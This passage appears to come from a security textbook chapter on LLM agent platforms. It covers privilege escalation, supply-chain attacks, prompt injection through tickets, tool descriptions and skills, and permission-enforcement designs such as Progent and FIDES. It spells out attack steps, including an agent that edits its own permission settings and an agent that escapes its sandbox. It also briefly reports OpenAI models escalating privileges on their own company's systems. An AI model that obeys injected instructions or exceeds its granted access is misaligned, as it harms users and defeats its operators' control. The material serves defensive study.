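Users seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve something larger. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. An application is therefore more likely to get a considered answer if it asks rarely and only about consequential actions.

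Sotiropoulos and colleagues include in OWASP's agentic list the risk that a person will approve a harmful action because the explanation for it is confident and polished. If the model writes the explanation, an attacker may have influenced it, so ordinary code should build the approval request from the actual call. In the GitHub case, the owner would have learned very little from "Create a pull request?" and needed to see that text from a private repository was about to appear in a public one.

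Approval also cannot replace the permission checks. An employee who is allowed to read 200 records has no authority to approve access to any others. An approval should apply only to the action she was shown. If she approves a refund on Friday and the customer's bank details change before the payment goes out on Monday, the application should ask her again.

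## Privilege escalation in agent platforms

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those granted, which lets an attacker pass checks that would otherwise stop them. A confused deputy, by contrast, misuses permissions it already has. If a malicious ticket makes the support assistant reveal another customer's address, the assistant has misused its access, but the attacker has no more rights than before. If the ticket makes the assistant give the attacker's account administrator rights, the attacker has escalated and can use them later without the assistant. The company then has to find and revoke those rights as well as fix the flaw.

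Privilege escalation is vertical when a user gains a higher role, as when a customer becomes an administrator, and horizontal when a user gains the permissions of someone with the same role, such as another customer. Agent platforms give attackers opportunities for both, since one server may run agents for several organizations, store their credentials and start programs for them.

### Paperclip and the import route

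Paperclip is an open-source platform for running what its developers call zero-human companies. A "company" in Paperclip is a group of agents with their tasks and settings. One server can host several companies, which should not have access to each other. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, Oasis Security, August 2026) describes three sets of flaws in the platform.

Each Paperclip agent has an adapter, which connects it to the program that does its work. One of these, the process adapter, starts whatever command the agent's configuration names. This is a deliberate feature, but it means that anyone who can add such an agent and start it can run commands on the server. CVE-2026-41679 let a stranger do both on any server that was reachable over a network and used the default settings for user accounts:

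1. The attacker registers an account. Registration was open by default, and the server did not verify email addresses.
2. The attacker requests a permanent key for Paperclip's command-line program and approves the request. Making a request required no login, and any signed-in user could approve it.
3. The attacker uses the key to import a new company. Only an administrator of the whole server could create a company directly, but the import route accepted any user's key. The imported file can define agents, including a process adapter and its command.
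4. The attacker starts the imported agent, and the server runs the command.

In step 4, the server correctly checked whether the caller belonged to the agent's company, but this gave no protection because the import had just made the attacker a member. According to the advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-68QG-G8MG-6PR7* (2026), a script can complete the attack in under 30 seconds. The attack does not require a language model, so this is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability.

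| Step | Violated property | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Registering | Authentication, because nobody verified who owned the account | Closed registration by default and verified email addresses (proposed in the advisory) |
| Approving the key | Authorization, because no independent person decided whether to issue it | A separate approver (proposed in the advisory) |
| Importing a company | Authorization, because the import route had a weaker check than the creation route | The same administrator check on both routes (adopted) |
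| Starting the agent | System integrity, because the server ran a stranger's command | Limits on adapters in imports, and approval of imported agents where required (adopted later) |

The advisory identifies the first two steps as the root cause, because they give any stranger a permanent key. Layani's later report attributes the flaw to importing a company and creating one having different checks. Paperclip fixed that mismatch but kept open registration, which it uses to bring in new users. Layani mentions no change to self-approval.

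The advisory's proposal to block self-approval would also be hard to apply as written. The server would have to reject an approval from the person who made the request, but it accepted requests without a login and so had no reliable record of who made them. People also normally approve their own command-line logins, so the rule would block legitimate ones. Limiting what a new user's key can do would be more practical.

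Paperclip's CVE record is more informative than most of those discussed so far because it lists improper authentication (CWE-287), missing authorization (CWE-862) and an insecure default (CWE-1188), so a reader can see which checks failed. However, the description in MITRE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) names 2026.416.0 as the fixed version, while the field that scanning software reads lists only versions before 2026.410.0 as affected. A scanner that relies on this field could miss a server that still needs the update.

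The flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA listed it as exploited on August 17, about four months after the fix and less than two weeks after Oasis published its report. ENISA gave the listing a confidence of 75% and did not specify the type of attack. The listing is fairly good evidence that someone broke into a Paperclip server, but it doesn't show when the attacks began or whether the report prompted them.

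### Keys for another company's agents

The advisory of April 10 warned that even after Paperclip repaired the import route, an attacker with a key could wait for the next authorization flaw. GitHub published an advisory on such a flaw six days later. GCVE's *GHSA-3XX2-MQJM-HG9X* (2026) describes how a user who belonged only to Company A could create a key for an agent in Company B. This is horizontal escalation, because the user gains access to another company without gaining a higher role.

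The server checked that the caller was signed in but not that the caller belonged to the company that owned the agent. It then issued a key bearing Company B's identity, so the key passed all later company checks. The attacker needed the agent's identifier, which is too long to guess, but Paperclip displayed agent identifiers in many ordinary places, such as agent lists and activity records. The same flaw let users list and cancel other companies' keys, so it also threatened availability.

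According to an advisory in GitLab's database, even a newly registered user who belonged to no company could create these keys, and the earlier patch had fixed one route but left the same type of mistake in another. Paperclip fixed the key routes in version 2026.416.0 by checking the caller's company, as neighboring routes already did.

Layani found other routes with missing checks. One returned data from an agent's run to anyone who knew the run's identifier, without checking the caller's company. Others gave people without a login the platform's instructions for agents and details of its configuration. These flaws mainly harmed confidentiality. They arose because the server could let unauthenticated requests continue and relied on each route to reject them, so a route was open if a programmer forgot the check. Layani recommends rejecting such requests by default and listing the few public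 exceptions, so that forgetting an entry would block legitimate users rather than expose the route.

### A web page with administrator rights

Paperclip's local mode, the default for developers working on their own computers, has no login. The server listens only on the loopback address, which a computer uses to contact itself, and Paperclip gave every request to that address administrator rights. Its developers assumed that only trusted programs on the same machine could send such requests, but a web browser on that machine also runs code from untrusted websites.

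Browsers normally stop a page from reading data from other sites. They identify a site partly by its name, and DNS, the internet's directory, lets a site's owner decide which address the name leads to. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker makes their site's name lead first to their own server and then to the visitor's computer. The browser still treats this as the same site, so it lets the page communicate with the local Paperclip server. In Layani's demonstration, the page then imported and started a malicious agent, which ran a command with the developer's permissions.

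This is an authentication failure, since Paperclip treated an address as proof of identity. VulnCheck's *Paperclip before 0.3.1 Remote Code Execution via DNS Rebinding* classifies the flaw as missing authorization (CWE-862). That label fits poorly because administrators are allowed to import and start agents, and the mistake was that Paperclip accepted a web page as an administrator.

NVD's *CVE-2026-77087 Detail* explains that the server did not check the site name that accompanies each request. A rebound request carries the attacker's site name, so version 0.3.1 can reject it. This stops the browser attack, but it does not authenticate local programs. If local requests still receive administrator rights, another program on the computer, such as a coding agent following injected instructions, can use those rights. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that the local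 mode should require explicit authentication as well as check site names. A login is inconvenient for a developer working alone, but the server could instead generate a secret at startup and share it only with its own interface, which would require little effort.

### An agent that edits its own permissions

An agent's permissions are often stored in a configuration file. If the agent can edit that file, it effectively has every permission the file could grant, not just those currently listed.

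Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, an account by one of the people who found CVE-2025-53773, describes privilege escalation in a coding assistant. Copilot could change files in the developer's project without asking, and a setting in one of those files could turn off confirmation for all of its actions, including shell commands. An attacker could get Copilot to change the setting and then run a command by placing an instruction in something it would read, such as source code or a web page. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction, so this is an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability.

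Copilot could remove the need for confirmation, so one successful injection affected every later action, whereas MoviePilot's agent, described earlier, could supply the confirmation for a single command. The finder reported the Copilot flaw on June 29, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that August. He recommends that a person approve file changes before they take effect. He also warns that when developers use several agents in one project, one agent can edit another's settings. Each agent's settings therefore need protection from the other agents as well.

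GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) classifies the Copilot flaw as command injection (CWE-77). That label describes the final step but not the authorization failure before it, which let Copilot change a setting that governed its own behavior. A developer who followed the label and only filtered dangerous commands would leave that setting open to change.

Paperclip had a similar flaw that could be exploited without a model. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026), anyone with an agent's key could edit that agent's configuration, which included a command the server ran when it prepared the agent's workspace. The key should have allowed only work inside the platform, but it let its holder run commands on the host. The repair has to restrict who can edit that command. The record classifies the flaw as CWE-78, operating-system command injection, which suggests neutralizing special characters, but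 that would not help because the whole field is meant to be a command.

Another field in an agent's configuration specified which instruction file the server loaded. OSV's *GHSA-3pw3-v88x-xj24* explains that anyone with an agent's key could change this field to make the server read other files on the host. The underlying mistake is the same, but the immediate harm is to confidentiality rather than the server's integrity.

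Running commands on the host with an agent's key has a CVSS score of 8.8, while creating keys in another company scores 9.9, even though vertical escalation is usually assumed to be worse. The ratings differ only on whether the damage extends beyond what the vulnerable component controls. The assessors answered yes for the second company and no for the host, although the host flaw's description says the attacker crosses from the agent's environment to the server. The 1.1-point gap reflects that judgment rather than the types of damage, so it is a weak reason to patch one flaw before the other.

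### A weak agent that asks a strong one

Agents can also escalate privileges through delegation, when a less privileged agent passes a task to a more privileged one that doesn't check who originally requested it.

AppOmni demonstrated this in Now Assist, ServiceNow's system of AI agents, in research separate from the account-linking flaw described earlier. The researcher made two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents available to an administrator. One could read and categorize support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. In a new ticket, he wrote an instruction to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new one, with help from other agents if necessary.

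When the administrator had the first agent process the malicious ticket, the agent could not carry out the ticket's instruction alone, so ServiceNow's software searched for a suitable helper and found the record agent. The record agent copied the restricted text using the administrator's permissions, and the ticket's author could then read the copy. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

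Copying the text misused the administrator's access but gave the attacker no lasting permission. In other tests, however, the researcher got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, which is vertical escalation. A company that sells a monitoring product for such agents ran the demonstration and reported no real victims. ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation, so counts of published vulnerabilities may not include the case.

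Passing the user's identity from one agent to the next would not have stopped the attack, because the record agent was already working for a known user, the administrator, who was allowed to read the tickets and assign roles. But the request came from the ticket's author. A useful check on the original requester therefore has to consider whose text led to the request, as the low-water-mark rule does.

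AppOmni recommends configuring ServiceNow to require the user's approval for tools that can change records or send email, and to put agents with different duties in separate teams. By default, ServiceNow puts agents that share a chat channel in one team and lets them find each other. Separate teams are the more dependable protection, because a ticket agent that cannot find the record agent cannot pass on an attacker's request, even if the user is inattentive. However, separate teams also prevent the agents from combining their abilities when the user wants them to.

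When one agent starts another, software can enforce a simpler limit:

Permissions(new agent) ⊆ Permissions(agent that started it)

When one agent starts another, the new agent should have no more permissions than the first. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, did not apply this rule to its sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) describes how an agent inside a sandbox could start another outside it. OpenClaw has refused such requests since version 2026.3.1, according to GCVE's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026).

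Checking permissions only when an agent starts is not enough, because agents can also influence others that are already running. OSV's *CVE-2026-32915* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let a low-privilege agent redirect or stop other agents started by the same parent. OpenClaw checked these requests against the parent's authority, so the agent could have work done with broader tool permissions than its own. Version 2026.3.11 fixed the flaw.

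Applied strictly, the subset rule would prevent much useful delegation, since an agent often asks another for help because it lacks a permission itself. For example, the support assistant could never ask the refund agent to make a payment. A workable exception would let the refund agent accept only a few defined requests and require it to check each one against the customer, the employee and the task.

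### The account that runs the server

An attacker who takes over Paperclip gains the operating-system permissions of the account that runs it. Layani notes that these may include access to source code, stored credentials and other services inside the company's network. Operators can reduce the damage by running the server under an account with few permissions, so the attacker needs another escalation to control the whole machine.

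That second step may be getting easier. In November 2026, OpenAI said its automated system had produced 948 working exploits in a test, each of which could give an ordinary user full control of a common version of Linux. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports an average cost of $1,279 per exploit. OpenAI concluded that a well-resourced attacker with a low-privilege account on a system without the latest patches should be considered to have full control. These are the company's own figures for an unreleased model, and few attackers can yet do the same. Still, a restricted account offers much less protection when the operating system is out of date.

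Privilege escalation can start without an outside attacker. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) that its models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure during internal security tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* that the models escalated their privileges there.

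## Supply-chain compromise through packages, models, tools and skills

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker changes something a company gets from a supplier. The company installs the altered version during routine work, so the attacker doesn't have to break into its servers. A package on an agent's server usually runs with the agent's permissions and can read the same keys.

A language-model application depends on suppliers for code and sometimes for skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

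| Supplied item | What a malicious supplier can change | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code package | Code that runs with the application's permissions | On installation, at startup or when the application uses that code |
| Model file | The model's behavior and, in some formats, code or templates | When a program loads the file, or at a later request |
| Dataset or reference text | What a model learns, or what a search returns | After the next training run, or at the next search that finds it |
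| Coding assistant | Its code and its standing instructions | When the user starts the updated version |
| Tool server | The tools' code, descriptions and replies | At the next update, or at any time if the supplier hosts the server |
| Skill | Instructions for the model and scripts for it to run | When the agent loads the skill or runs a script |

Poisoned training data is hard to trace because the altered examples don't remain as separate files in the finished model. Poisoned reference text takes effect faster. In the Context7 case described earlier, instructions stored with a library's documentation could reach a developer's agent the next time it made an ordinary request.

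### LiteLLM and the stolen publishing token

LiteLLM is a Python package that many applications use as a gateway to language models. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, which exposed an access token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes this origin as believed but not confirmed, since the investigation was still open.

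The attacker apparently uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The malicious code never entered the project's public source repository, so a developer who read the source would not have found it.

The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It sent what it found to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server file. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the compromise to PyPI, says version 1.82.8 also contained a file that runs automatically. That version could therefore probably steal keys from applications that never started the gateway.

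LiteLLM says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts over 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 installations, so the longer period fits the download count much better. A company that checked only 40 minutes of its logs could miss an infected installation. LiteLLM advises checking everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

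The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, because automated builds may download the same package many times a day. But it does show how many systems accept new code without review. The malicious versions had about 780 downloads a minute over the longer period, from which PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway, was unaffected because it specified fixed versions. Some companies may have received the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency.

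FutureSearch also reports that someone using the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub, and that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. Users therefore need warnings from a source that an attacker can't silence by taking over the project.

### Model files that run code

A model file mostly contains weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, but can also contain other things. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code* (2024) describes how the Transformers library deserialized one kind of model file without proper checks (CVE-2024-11394). If a user opened a malicious file, an attacker's code could run with that user's permissions.

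The Zero Day Initiative sent a researcher's report to Hugging Face in September 2024. Hugging Face rejected it a month later, and the advisory appeared in November without a patch. The advisory doesn't give the reason for the rejection. A maintainer could argue that loading such a file is like running a program, which people should do only if they trust the source, but this is defensible only if users know that a model file can be a program.

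A flaw in SGLang, a program that serves models to applications, allowed a malicious model file to run Python code on the server through its chat template rather than its weights (CVE-2026-5760). A chat template is text that defines how to arrange a conversation before the model processes it, and model files in the GGUF format can include one. SGLang processed this template with a general template engine and no sandbox, which allowed the code to run.

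CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that the code ran when SGLang received a request to rerank documents (sort them by relevance to a question). An honest employee could send this request. A company might load the model, confirm that it answers questions normally and see no sign of the attack until somebody used reranking.

CERT/CC published the flaw on April 20, 2026, after receiving no response from SGLang's maintainers. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, the project accepted a fix on April 29 that processes the template in a sandbox, and version 0.5.11 includes it. Both model-file flaws are vulnerabilities in the LLM ecosystem.

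### An instruction inside Amazon Q

In July 2025 an outsider added a prompt to Amazon Q's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the prompt instructed an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the change entered the public source code on July 13 and that Amazon released it to customers in version 1.84.0 on July 17.

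AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the extension's build system. The hacker told 404 Media that they had simply submitted a proposed change. Both accounts could be true if the proposed change gave the hacker access to the token, but the bulletin doesn't describe that step.

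A syntax error prevented the added code from starting the agent, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon’s AI Assistant* (2025) reports over 950,000 installations of the extension. That total covers all versions, so it is an upper limit on how many people might have received the version with the added code.

*CVE-2025-8217*, a record from Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, lists a CVSS score of 4.0, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. The score is reasonable for code that could not work, but it understates the failure in Amazon's release process. With the same access and working code, the attacker could have caused a serious loss of availability.

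### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes the code of an MCP server that lets agents send email. On September 15, 2025, an unaffiliated developer uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, a registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its server on npm, so users had no official package to compare with the upload.

The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to September 17. From then on, the package secretly copied every email it sent to an address that the developer controlled, so any password-reset link or confidential document in an agent's email could leak. Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, says the tool had become part of developers' daily work, but the reported dates put the malicious version only two days after the first upload. Most users probably trusted Postmark's name more than the package's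 record.

The package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimates that about 300 organizations used it and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day. Koi admits that this estimate is a guess. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, each by a different organization that sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

Human approval would not have helped, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the agent's request. An employee asked to approve the email would have seen only the intended recipient. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept working.

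### A tool description that changes after approval

The backdoor in postmark-mcp was ordinary code, so a programmer could have found the added line by comparing two versions. A tool server can also change an agent's behavior without any code change. When a client connects to an MCP server, it receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it expects. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that a description is free text of any length, and that agent frameworks copy it word for word into the model's context. The model therefore reads a tool's documentation as part of its prompt, whereas a conventional program ignores the documentation of the functions it calls.

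Text from the server can influence the model at three points. The tool's description can affect the model's plan, the argument descriptions can affect what the model sends, and the tool's reply can affect what the model does next.

Suppose the support assistant uses an outside supplier's server to translate tickets. The supplier adds a sentence to the tool's description, claiming that translations are more accurate if the request includes the customer's account details. The model may then start sending those details to the supplier, even though the assistant's code, its standing instructions and the supplier's translation code haven't changed. The description can also influence the model's plan even if it never calls the tool.

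A user typically approves a tool once, but the server can send a different description later. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, calls this a rug pull. It reports that MCP clients in March 2026 did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. A security review before approval therefore does not cover later changes to the description.

A client can detect such changes with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different hash. If H is the hash function, the client uses the tool only while

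H(current definition) = H(approved definition)

If the two differ, it blocks the tool until someone reads the new text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a more elaborate proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The supplier signs each definition, and any functional change requires a new signature and new authorization from the user.

Functional changes are hard to identify because a model may respond to any word in a tool's description, whereas rewording a description in ordinary software changes nothing. Requiring approval for every edit, including corrected spelling, would be the safe rule, but it would add to the approval fatigue described earlier. Neither method covers the tool's replies or the code behind it. If postmark-mcp had used signed definitions, its developer could still have added the hidden recipient without changing the signed text.

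### Credentials leaked by agent skills

A skill can expose a user to attack through both its text and its code. The model reads the instructions in the skill's folder and uses the scripts there to carry them out. Many frameworks run those scripts directly on the user's computer, where they can read the same files and environment variables as the agent.

To find out how often skills leak credentials, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined a marketplace called SkillsMP. They recorded all 170,226 of its skills on February 12, 2026, and selected a random 10%, or 17,022, for study:

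1. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 skills.
2. They ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials. Each skill had three normal runs and three in which the content it processed included a malicious instruction. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or one attacked run.
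3. Three reviewers compared each skill's behavior with its stated purpose. They judged 907 skills harmless, 437 careless and 83 malicious.

Together the careless and malicious skills make up 3.1% of the sample. If the same share holds for the whole marketplace, about 5,200 skills leak credentials, including about 830 that do so deliberately. Random sampling error is small with so many skills, but the method has larger uncertainties. Its detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a credential copied from one variable to another, so it would have missed some leaks. On the other hand, 237 of the 437 careless skills behaved normally in ordinary use and were labeled careless only because they leaked in at least one attacked run. Some of them might not leak with a model that resists injection better.

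The 520 skills contain 1,708 separate issues. Carelessness accounts for 1,371 of these:

| Type of careless leak | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials in debugging messages and other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Credentials written into the skill's files | 249 | 107 |
| Credentials passed or stored insecurely, for example in command arguments | 110 | 77 |
| Credentials left in temporary files, command histories or similar | 5 | 5 |

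Printed output accounts for 73.5% of the careless issues, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. While testing a script, a developer may add a line that prints an access token and forget to remove it before publishing. In a conventional program, the token would appear on the user's own screen, but an agent framework captures whatever the script prints and adds it to the model's context. An attacker can then inject an instruction telling the model to reveal the token.

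Only 68 of the 520 affected skills actively sent credentials to an attacker. With most of the others, an attacker would still need a way to read the conversation or manipulate the agent. Chen and colleagues conclude that 89.6% of the affected skills are exploitable because they leaked credentials while running, but this is true only in a broad sense of "exploitable".

The team also finds that 397 of the leaks involve both a skill's text and its code, and argues that a scanner has to analyze the two together. The study's numbers weaken this argument somewhat. In the first step, only 111 skills raised suspicion in both their text and their code, so a search of one part alone must have flagged at least 286 of the 397. Joint analysis may be necessary to confirm a leak, but scanning one part is often enough to flag a skill for closer inspection.

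About 72% of the skills with credentials written into their files showed signs of AI-assisted programming in their development history. Without the same figure for skills that don't leak credentials, this doesn't show that AI tools make the mistake more likely.

The malicious skills were often crude. One offered weather forecasts but also read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. SkillsMP removed all 83 after the team reported them, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where credentials were written into files. But more than 50 independent copies of the repositories still contained credentials that developers had removed from the originals. Deleting a credential from a published skill doesn't disable it, so its owner also has to revoke it. The team also found one malicious payload in 330 files under 15 different skill names, so searching by name is a poor way to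 remove it.

### One route, several violated goals

"Supply chain" describes how an attack arrives. In the LiteLLM attack, authenticity failed because the packages only appeared to come from the maintainers. Integrity failed because an outsider had changed the product, and users then lost the confidentiality of their keys. Amazon Q's malicious release was authentic because it came from Amazon, but its contents had lost integrity.

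The developer of postmark-mcp was authorized to update his own package, but he violated authenticity by using Postmark's name and confidentiality by copying the emails. With SGLang, a malicious file could come from its stated author and reach the user unaltered, making it authentic and intact, but loading it could still compromise the server's integrity.

The supply-chain label applied to 44% of the annotated GitHub advisories discussed earlier. It gives a team a reason to examine its suppliers, but the team still has to choose a check that fits the failure.

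### What hashes, signatures and inventories prove

Five common checks provide different evidence:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The installer requests the same version each time | Whether the file behind that version number has changed |
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody recorded earlier | Whether the recorded file was safe |
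| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed exactly this file | Whether the signer is honest and still controls the key |
| Build attestation | Which automated process published the file | Whether the source code was malicious |
| Component inventory | Which components and versions an application contains | Whether any of them is malicious |

Pinning an earlier version would have kept the malicious LiteLLM packages out. PyPI recommends lock files, which record a hash as well as a version number for every package. A company would still need to review each package before recording its hash, because a lock file created with the hash of version 1.82.8 would have reinstalled the malware.

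A hash can also identify a bad file. AWS published the hash of Amazon Q 1.84.0 with its advice to remove that version. LiteLLM compared earlier releases with the source code, then published their hashes so users could confirm that they had a clean copy.

A valid signature shows who published an item and that nobody has altered it since, but it is not evidence that the item is safe. If Amazon had signed version 1.84.0, the signature would have been genuine. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version with the same key, and the signature might have exposed him only if someone had checked whether the key belonged to Postmark.

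The user also needs the right public key. Since the attack, LiteLLM has signed its Docker images, and it recommends fetching the key from a fixed point in the project's history. If users used whatever key the project currently displayed, an attacker who controlled the project could replace both the image and the key, and the replaced image would still pass verification.

Build attestations can help detect attacks like the one on LiteLLM. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system gives an automated release process a short-lived credential and records that the release came from that process. A package uploaded directly with a stolen token would lack this record. LiteLLM adopted the system only after the attack, so a missing record would not have warned users at the time. Such a record would not have exposed the Amazon Q attack, because Amazon's own process built and released the malicious version.

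PyPI also recommends a cooldown, refusing packages newer than, for example, three days. That would have blocked the LiteLLM malware and a related attack on a package called telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. Three days would have been too short in the other two cases. AWS published its bulletin six days after releasing the malicious extension, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) recorded postmark-mcp as malicious nine days after version 1.0.16 appeared. A longer cooldown would catch more attacks but would also delay security fixes, which is dangerous when attackers start probing for a new flaw within hours. PyPI therefore advises pairing a cooldown with a scanner that identifies urgent updates, so that these can be installed without waiting.

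A component inventory is most useful after someone discovers a compromise. A company that had one in March 2026 could have searched it for the two LiteLLM versions, including copies installed by other packages, to find out which systems' keys to replace. Koi claims that MCP servers do not appear in companies' inventories. That is a vendor's generalization, but an inventory designed for code packages could easily omit tool servers, model files and skills. An agent's inventory should list all of these, with hashes where possible. For a tool server that the supplier hosts, the company can record the address and the approved descriptions, but not a hash of the code, because it never receives a copy.

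## Enforcing permissions outside the model

Hashes and inventories help a company confirm which components its agent contains, but an agent built entirely from genuine components can still follow malicious instructions in a ticket. To limit the damage, a component that those instructions cannot sway has to decide whether to allow each action. Ordinary code can do this because it checks each request against fixed rules and does not interpret the text that led to it. In OWASP's announcement of September 2, 2026, Steve Wilson, the founder of the OWASP language-model list, similarly recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

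The alternative is to ask a model to police itself, for example by adding a reminder to every tool result that it should ignore any instructions inside. This is cheap, but the model that has to obey the reminder is the same one the attacker is trying to persuade. A separate classifier can remove suspicious sentences first, but it still judges wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, describe a bill that passed such a classifier because it looked like an ordinary invoice with a new payee account. No sentence in it read as an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker. (This team is separate from the one behind the LiLCVE dataset, whose first author is also named Ma.)

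Three research designs move permission decisions out of the model and into ordinary code. To compare them, suppose an employee asks the support assistant to set priorities for three tickets and reply to their authors. Customer A's ticket contains hidden instructions to mark it as urgent, issue a refund, and include customer B's home address in the reply. Customer B wrote one of the other two tickets, so the assistant has a legitimate reason to open B's account.

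### Progent: rules for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a framework that checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule allows or forbids one tool and can restrict its arguments to certain values or patterns. In the support assistant, Progent would work as follows:

1. A language model reads the employee's request and the list of available tools, and writes the first rules. It has not seen any ticket yet. It might allow the assistant to read the three tickets and their authors' accounts, set those tickets' priorities, and reply to those authors.
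2. Whenever the assistant requests a tool, ordinary code compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and the code also blocks any call that no rule allows. The assistant receives an error message with the reason, so it can carry on with the rest of the task.
3. After a tool returns a result, a language model may propose new rules that take the result into account.
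4. An SMT solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, compares the proposed rules with the current ones.

If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow, the framework adopts new rules P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, because the set of permitted actions can only shrink until somebody approves an expansion.

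The refund fails at step 2 because no rule allows it. In step 3, the ticket might fool the model into proposing a refund rule, but the solver would classify the proposal as an expansion. This largely answers the earlier objection that a model should not set its own limits after reading a malicious ticket.

However, the solver proves only that the new rules permit nothing that the first rules didn't, so the new rules may still be wrong. If the first rules let the assistant write to any address, a false address in a ticket could lead the model to narrow them to the attacker's address alone. An attacker could also trick the model into removing a permission the assistant needs, which would stop the task.

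Customer A's other two instructions could succeed. The task requires setting priorities, so the assistant is allowed to mark the ticket as urgent. It is also allowed to read B's account and write to A, and a rule about arguments cannot reliably detect B's address in a free-text reply. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, or attacks on the text an agent produces. A rule that matches patterns in shell commands would have the same weaknesses as the command filters described earlier, so an agent with a shell still needs a sandbox.

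The team tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools, with GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the rules. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten other scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules that people wrote by hand reduced the rate to zero.

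In the main AgentDojo test, the framework approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% attack success rate reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, not the strength of the mathematical guarantee. The initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little extra work, but the experiment assumed a reviewer who was well aware of security risks.

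### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Progent misses the leaked address because its rules do not track where the text of a reply came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft design called FIDES that does. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the application combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, which is Biba's low-water-mark rule with only two levels. The readers of the result are those who could read both pieces:

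readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the staff and customer A may read A's ticket, and the staff and customer B may read B's account. Only the staff may read a text based on both, because {staff, A} ∩ {staff, B} = {staff}.

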